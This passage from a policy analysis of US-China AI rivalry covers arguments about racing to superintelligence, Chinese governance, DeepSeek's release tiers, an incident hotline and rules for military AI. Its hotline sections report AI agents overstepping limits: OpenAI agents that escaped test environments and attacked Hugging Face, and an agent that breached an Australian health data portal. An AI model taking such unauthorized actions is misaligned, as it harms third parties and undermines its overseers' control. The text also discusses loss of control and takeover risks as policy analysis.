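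The case for winning first assumes that rivals will not stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race narrative comes almost entirely from people linked to the United States. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd behavior for a country in a race for survival. But public behavior is weak evidence about secret plans, and the premise holds even if China would only continue at its present pace while America slowed.

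Even that is less certain than it sounds, because part of China's pace comes from following American laboratories. ChinaTalk considers a case in which those laboratories hold back each new model for six more months of safety tests. If following them saves China about six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. China might therefore slow down without any agreement, though the effect would presumably fade if a slowdown lasted long enough for China to catch up.

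According to the same analysis, limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This supports the third premise, that a lead can last, and so strengthens the case for primacy. But it also weakens the case against slowing down, because the United States could probably accept some limits and stay ahead. Theft could still erase the lead. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the laboratories were handing their key secrets to China "on a silver platter". If he was right, faster progress would mostly give spies more valuable secrets to steal.

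The fourth premise has some theoretical support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful when capabilities are public. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead for extra safety work, and then to oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and would then accept American terms or submit to defeat at a tolerable cost. It also assumes Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won.

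The nuclear record on bargaining from strength is mixed. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. It agreed to limits in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. Supporters of bargaining from strength can cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed NATO's deployment of new missiles in Europe. But NATO had deployed those missiles to match Soviet ones, so the case supports parity at least as much as dominance. Bessent is now trying something similar, combining a tighter chip rule with an agenda for talks on AI safety. As of mid-November, the talks had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times.

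### The Manhattan Trap

Critics usually dispute the premises of the case for winning first, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the most important ones. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. For the advantage to be decisive, capability would have to jump too quickly for rivals to keep up, and the new system would have to defeat their nuclear deterrent. The paper argues that under these conditions, a state that races puts itself in extreme danger.

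The first danger is war. A Chinese government that understood all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was complete, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and gamble that the fighting would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to.
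- The United States keeps its project secret. That is very unlikely for something that needs so much power, construction and staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can get in and has more reason to attack if they can't.

If the United States gets past this danger and completes the system, it might then lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but a machine that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers, and the sudden jump that makes it decisive also leaves them the least time to learn how to control it. The last danger arises if its makers do keep control. The few people directing the system, in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans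 that the United States had over China. That would make a coup much easier, and the race would have undermined the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

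But the result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2, which assumes that war, loss of control and tyranny would make victory almost worthless. Someone who thinks the United States could manage those dangers might put victory at 9, and then holding back requires 50% confidence that the rival will hold back too. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back. So the disagreement is about how bad winning would be, which calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't settle.

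Officials like Vance and Sacks can reply more simply that they never assumed a sudden, decisive jump. Katzke and Futerman largely concede this, noting that the dominant view in Washington is that America should keep a general technological advantage, which need not involve a race to superintelligence. Their paper is aimed at Aschenbrenner and at proposals like the 2024 recommendation by a congressional advisory commission for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But without such a jump, America could survive coming second for a few months, so the case for putting speed first loses most of its urgency.

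The argument about war is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, especially while politicians treat superintelligence as science fiction. They acknowledge, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Still, a government can believe in AI enough to spend heavily on it without being willing to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman's three ways out do not cover this middle position, which Beijing and Washington may both hold.

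Someone who favors racing could also accept all these dangers and argue that a Chinese victory would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, knowing that it is risking human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision. So would a large enough risk of war. If building also brought an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster would be 23.5%, and the United States would do better not to build, even without an agreement.

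### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

A country or company that is ahead in AI could delay reaching some capability and use the time to make the technology safer. Whether any has done so is a separate question. Funding safety research while developing at full speed doesn't count as using a lead this way.

By this standard, the American government has not used any of its lead. Trump has ruled out slowing down, and nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, so it is hard to see when the government would have any to spare. Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer to meeting the standard, though the delay was also meant to protect the company's model weights.

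The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The United States started it for fear of a German bomb, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left because its original purpose was gone, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, so this is not a clean test, but it does show that an organisation built to win a race may carry on after its rival has dropped out.

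Aschenbrenner expects the United States to use its lead to make time for safety research during the rapid phase when AI is improving itself. A delay then would sacrifice far more progress than a delay now. At ten times the present pace, a six-week pause would give up more than a year of progress at today's rate. He hopes safety research would also speed up, because AI would be doing much of it.

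## Development first, with rules under the United Nations: the Chinese position

The Chinese government also wants to lead in AI, but its officials seldom talk in public about winning. They talk instead about growth at home, access for poorer countries and rules made through the United Nations. TC260, a national standards committee, set out the priorities in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework gives development and safety equal weight, but calls promoting AI innovation the foremost task. It doesn't settle which should give way when a safety measure would slow development, a question that any agreement with the United States would have to resolve.

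### Growth, chips and open models

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan treats AI mainly as a way to make the rest of the economy more productive. Its headline targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Beijing also wants Chinese AI to run on Chinese chips. According to Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda*, in September 2025 regulators reportedly banned companies from buying one of the Nvidia chips they could still buy, and Huawei announced a three-year plan for new chips. President Xi Jinping blames foreign restrictions. In July 2026 he objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

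China offers other countries open-weight models and training. After Vance criticised authoritarian AI in Paris, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that AI should be open-source and easier to get, according to the Global Times. Xi has since promised an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

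This generosity has a commercial and political side. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, urges China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to use Chinese AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. Di doesn't speak for the government. His proposal closely resembles the White House's export programme.

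Chinese officials also insist that people must stay in control of AI. An official statement quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) calls for ensuring that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection shows what Chinese officials are willing to say rather than what they usually stress.

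### The organisation in Shanghai

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. It asks countries to build digital infrastructure, share data, agree technical standards, help poorer states and cooperate on testing and emergency response, with the UN as the main forum. It sets no limits on capability and no penalties. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, described progress a year later and pointed to China's annual World AI Conference as a platform for exchange (China's Foreign Ministry, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

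China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day as the plan. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, WAICO would harmonise technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI.

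China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, bringing the total to 36, according to Fudan University's AI governance research center, CGAIG (2026). The organisation still seemed to be at the signature stage in December 2026, with no public sign that the agreement had entered into force.

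Chinese officials call WAICO a supplement to the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But it is outside the UN system and based in China, the only known signatory that builds frontier models. It could therefore spread Chinese standards without affecting the race at the frontier. Even at full strength, it would belong at step 3, common standards, and its members could still develop AI as they saw fit.

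Beijing is open to bilateral talks as well as the UN route. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new incident channel with Washington meant that China was adopting the narrower American approach. He said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

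Two days after Amodei's September essay, a Reuters reporter asked Guo about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo replied that AI mattered to all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper governance.

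When Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate, the ministry added a fuller answer to its transcript of 15 September. Guo said that AI was developing at "incredible speed", which made it all the more important to regulate it and to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited Framework 3.0, released the day before. He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

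Guo accepted that AI might escape control, but he neither endorsed nor rejected a slower pace, which left Beijing uncommitted and free to negotiate later.

Chinese suspicion of the calls for a slowdown starts with Amodei's other proposals. *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, lists them: no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment for China, and action against smuggling, distillation and the remote use of foreign data centers. Amodei expected these measures to widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. American companies would thus slow down by choice and could speed up again at will, while China would slow down because others had denied it the means to continue. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on those terms would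 look like from Beijing's perspective.

The timing of the September essay made matters worse. In May, Anthropic had published a paper on two possible futures. In one, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of trying to slow China instead of seeking dialogue. Days before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

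Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, gives a more careful version of the complaint in Lianhe Zaobao. He accepts that security or intellectual property could justify each of Amodei's measures, but argues that a measure becomes competition policy if it is judged by whether it delays Chinese AI. He would begin with a few risks that neither side wants and that both can verify. In August, a social media account of the state broadcaster had similarly called for the two countries to jointly draw the line between real security threats and mere competition, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

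The Chinese and American governments disagree even about what counts as a safety risk. Framework 3.0 lists supply cut-offs caused by foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis. American officials defend the same controls as a safety measure. If negotiators used the Chinese list as their agenda, they would have to discuss chip controls from the start.

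China's security services also fear the American models themselves. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that such systems could find software flaws at scale and endanger China's critical infrastructure. American officials worry about Chinese AI for much the same reason, and this mutual fear can start a security dilemma.

The suspicion applies more to Amodei's package than to slowing down in general. Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it might let China overtake the United States, so Washington sees an advantage for China in a plan that Beijing sees as containment. But even an equal freeze would favor whoever was ahead when it started. China made the same objection in 1963, when it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud by which the nuclear powers meant to keep their monopoly. It tested its own bomb the next year and joined the Non-Proliferation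 Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that China may find limits easier to accept once it has caught up.

### Is China racing toward general AI?

The answer depends partly on which people or institutions in China are meant. The government's plans suggest a focus on applications. AI Plus, for example, sets targets for adoption. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, who wrote the introduction to Di's essay, thinks the leadership has so far favored specific uses over what she calls America's "messianic pursuit of superintelligence". But she considers Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems "no less messianic".

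Spending is further evidence of this. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025. Chinese experts also seem to be in less of a hurry. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

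Several developers, however, say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Both men had reasons to sound ambitious, since Liang was competing for researchers and Wu sells computing power. But the heads of American AI companies have the same incentives, and few people conclude that they are insincere.

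The state has also paid attention to general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to its development, although the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". Framework 3.0 says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. So Beijing almost certainly knows the idea behind the American race, whether or not it expects the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts.

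Plans for compute are more ambiguous. Huawei promised a cluster of more than 520,000 chips for late 2026 and claimed it would outstrip the one xAI had built. Transformer doubted that Huawei could deliver, because the chips need fast memory that China struggles to make. SemiAnalysis expected the leading Chinese supplier to produce enough of this memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 units of an earlier Huawei chip. A cluster the size Huawei promised would serve either purpose, since running AI for hundreds of millions of users also takes enormous computing power.

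Most likely, the government mainly wants AI to be widely used, while some of China's best laboratories want general AI but lack the chips to pursue it at American scale. But nearly all the evidence for a focus on applications comes from years when China was short of chips, so it can't show whether China chose that focus or was forced into it. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. If China obtained plenty of advanced chips and still put adoption first, the case that it isn't racing would be much stronger.

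### What the rules and the companies promise

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but its rules mostly address dangers other than recursive self-improvement. Its binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. The rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they wouldn't cover the start of recursive self-improvement, when a laboratory would use an unreleased model to design its successor.

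Framework 3.0 comes closer to addressing frontier risks, but it is voluntary guidance. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, which gives it more force than "voluntary" suggests. The framework's appendix on agents recommends giving each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for risky actions.

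Some of this is becoming compulsory. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior by agents, and officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. In September a senior official at the internet regulator warned about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, as OpenAI's had done in July. Beijing has not proposed embedded evaluators and relies instead on duties for developers and on outside testing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe the science of such tests as immature in China and everywhere else.

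In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments from a Chinese industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behavior. DeepSeek went further in December 2026 with a policy that sorts models into three levels, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | Capability of the model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights |
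| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against safety red lines, strict safeguards and explicit approval; before publishing weights, also tests with the safeguards removed |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis against red lines; no published weights unless DeepSeek shows an ample safety margin and records it internally |

This is a real constraint for a company that became known for giving its models away, and it would begin to matter once DeepSeek caught up. China's offer of open models to the world might then exclude the best ones. But the stated restriction at L3 applies to publishing the weights, so DeepSeek could still build and use such a model.

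The levels also depend on what rivals have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 78 on some scale and the best model anywhere scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 80 is then at L2. If Alibaba releases an open-weight model that scores 82, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs no red-line analysis, although it is no safer than before. This makes some sense, because withholding a model protects nobody if a stronger one is already free to download. But if Alibaba adopted the same rule, each company's releases would loosen the conditions on the other's.

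## Competing while managing accidents: the talks between Washington and Beijing

Washington wants to win the AI race, and Beijing sees most proposals to slow down as attempts to contain China, so in 2026 the two governments were far from a deal on the pace of AI. They did agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. Supporters of this approach think rivals can compete as hard as they like and still cooperate on the few events that would hurt them both.

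### Why a rival would give a warning

Two kinds of accident cause most of the worry. An AI agent built in one country might get out of control and damage a hospital or a power grid in the other, whose government could mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. Or an AI system used by the armed forces might misidentify a military exercise as the start of a war, and a commander might act on its advice.

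Warning another country about an AI accident avoids much of the trust problem that makes a shared slowdown hard. A government whose company has lost control of an agent wants the victim to know that it was an accident, even if the victim would never send such a warning itself. Sending the warning takes no chips or research time.

Suppose such an accident has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and the victim wrongly retaliates half the time. The chance of an unintended conflict is then 5% a year. If warnings cut wrongful retaliation to one case in ten, the chance of conflict falls to 1%. The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning is the same whoever is ahead in AI.

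Warnings, however, reveal what an agent can do and where its safeguards failed, and they may expose a company to lawsuits. They can also be lies, because a government that attacked on purpose has good reason to call the attack an accident.

Suppose that 60% of serious AI attacks from one country are accidents, and that its government falsely reports half of the deliberate ones as accidents. If the government also reports every real accident, a report raises the victim's confidence that the attack was an accident from 60% to 75%. If it learns of only half the real accidents in time to report them, a report leaves the victim's confidence at 60%. Evidence that an attacker would be very reluctant to hand over, such as the AI agent's logs or a way to shut the agent down, would help much more. If such evidence came with every accident and only a tenth of deliberate attacks, it would raise the victim's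 confidence to 94%.

### The hotline comparison

Some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The original was a pair of teleprinters. Both sides wanted faster communication after one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

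The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, with Soviet warships nearby. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American planes were on their way to the ship, and why. The message revealed nothing about American weapons, and it gave Soviet commanders an innocent explanation for the planes they were about to see.

An AI channel would be harder to use well. The Soviet and American governments controlled their own nuclear weapons and would normally have known if one was missing. Private companies run most frontier models, and a government may be among the last to hear of an accident. Even the company may not know; OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, according to its August report on the incident.

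Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI accidents. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. They had set up their hotline eight years earlier, so starting the AI channel without a list of incidents that would trigger its use was not a serious failing. But the AI list will be harder to write, because AI agents take small unauthorized actions fairly often and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter.

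A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing refused a call from the US defense secretary. It had suspended talks on safety at sea the previous August, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan. Those talks later resumed, and in November 2026 the two militaries met in Shanghai to review how well each had followed their shared rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). So the two countries can run a safety arrangement with written rules and a yearly review, but they have been much worse at keeping one open during the disputes it is meant for.

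### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a meeting in California six months earlier. American officials said beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or bargain over export controls. In Geneva, they complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The talks reached step 1, talking, on the six-step scale.

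Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge. It belongs at step 4, limits that each side promises, because it rules something out. But it didn't provide for inspections or define control, and it left open whether AI could prepare the options or sort the warnings that a president sees. The pledge also required little change from either country, since Washington had already adopted the same rule as policy in 2022 and there was no sign that either country planned to let a machine launch its missiles.

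Little further cooperation had followed the pledge by May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in mid-May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent promised a "protocol", which he said would above all keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had recently held back a model called Mythos out of a similar fear that hackers would misuse it. Neither side published a protocol at the time. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University advised discussing disputes like the one over chip exports in separate meetings, to improve the atmosphere.

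The governments did nearly the opposite. They held the first session in the United States during the eighth round of their trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks ran from 20 to 23 September, and the two trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, also lead the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This has some advantages, since both men are senior and meet often. But neither specialises in AI or military crises, and a quarrel over tariffs could now easily stop the talks about accidents.

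Before the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Each government then published its own version of what the leaders had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
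| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings | An agreement to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | An agreement to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

The two accounts match in substance, which is a good sign between governments that often publish conflicting accounts of the same meeting. They differ on what to call AI. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to refer to it as "super intelligence", but the Chinese government still wrote "AI" the next day. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an ordinary rogue agent could take "SI incident" literally and claim that the agent didn't qualify. That seems unlikely, but the mismatch shows that the White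 House may describe a point as agreed when Beijing doesn't repeat it.

Both governments promised to create a channel, but neither said it was already operating. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also did not specify which agencies would run it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may prove more important than the AI channel if an AI system ever sets off a military scare.

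### What would count as an incident

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested a warning when an AI agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

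These thresholds would produce very different channels. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might well fall short of Chan's, because it didn't shut down anything like a hospital. A low threshold would give officials regular practice and help each side learn how the other's systems fail, but officials might also stop reading the messages carefully. If the threshold were high, the first real message might come in the middle of a crisis, between people who had never used the channel. One compromise would be to have technical staff exchange routine reports and to reserve urgent calls for serious harm.

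Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects the command of nuclear weapons. If criminals or terrorists carried out an attack, the two governments could help each other find the source. If one of the governments was behind it, they could use the channel only for denials or threats.

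Triolo also points to work that each country would have to do at home. Each government would need to require its companies to report serious incidents to it, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to pass a report on. They would probably need technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Without domestic reporting, both governments may be unaware of serious incidents. The channel would also leave out other countries. It would not have helped Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals.

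Bessent was a little more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would be step 2 and could lead to common standards at step 3. It would also be more sensitive than sending warnings, because a good test of whether a model can hack a power grid would also help developers build one that can.

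Accounts of the speech differ on whether the channel existed by then. The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed to establish it, while Hong Kong's etnet said a mechanism for direct alerts had already been set up. Even if etnet is right, there is no known case of anyone using it.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on limits for military AI, which he described in several ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

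A promise to involve humans in every decision is different from a promise that a human will launch each major operation. Under the first, a ship's crew could not leave its guns on automatic against incoming missiles. Navies do this now because crews may have only seconds to react. Under the second, a general could approve a campaign and leave every strike to machines. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks which of these Washington means, and the administration hasn't explained.

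The Chinese account is much vaguer. According to Xinhua's report, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own statement, not a joint commitment, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

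Trump's remarks support Bessent's account only in general terms. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Perhaps the leaders did agree on a military rule and Beijing chose not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned Xi's standard line about human control into something more specific. The Lima pledge shows that Beijing is willing to accept such a rule in writing, which makes its silence in 2026 harder to explain. It seems safest to treat the understanding as an American description of a conversation. It belongs at step 4 if Bessent is right, but it is still at step 1 on the Chinese account.

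Unlike a warning about an accident, the rule that humans stay in charge of military AI affects competition, although Bessent insisted that it has "nothing to do with competition". Waiting for a person to decide takes time, and an army that skips the wait can act before its enemy does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to gain this kind of speed. The United States is pushing in the same direction, and at the end of September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Each side would therefore give up some speed by following the rule, and would want to know that the other was following it too. That would be hard to check, because from outside, a strike that a person approved looks the same as one that a machine ordered. Neither government has explained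 how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A rule requiring human involvement might not prevent mistakes even if both sides followed it. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless the limits are clearly defined. This has happened with much simpler machines. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the plane as an enemy missile. Soldiers were involved in the decision, but they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. To prevent similar mistakes, a rule would have to specify how much time and information the human gets.

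### The November round and the Miami summit

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it won't accept limits that keep it behind, and the United States won't help it close the gap. He still saw some value in talks as a way to understand the risks and build confidence. Shenzhen is only weak evidence against his view, which would be in doubt only if Bessent's version proved right and both governments acted on it.

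The supporters don't expect much more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called a conversation about each country's view of the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could provide a foundation. They differ from McGuire mainly over whether small results lead to larger ones. The record since Geneva is discouraging, because the first round of talks led to nothing for two years and the 2026 revival began almost from scratch.

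The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. On 21 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, though no other outlet seems to have reported the date. Three days later, Gilad Abiri still described it in the Chinese outlet Caixin as set for November, and proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place. When a new US-China working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry had announced the first AI session in September about as quickly. A completed AI round would therefore probably have become public soon afterwards, unless the two sides preferred to keep it quiet until their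 leaders met.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where trade will be the pressing issue. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders also promised in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and that the Chinese government mentioned more cooperation on AI. That plan would be a natural place to name the officials who run the incident channel, list what they must report and set a date for a test message. It could also settle what the leaders agreed about military AI. But He and Bessent would have to negotiate all this alongside tariffs,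 rare earths and chips, and if the truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue may collapse too.

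## Slowing down together: the proposals from inside the industry

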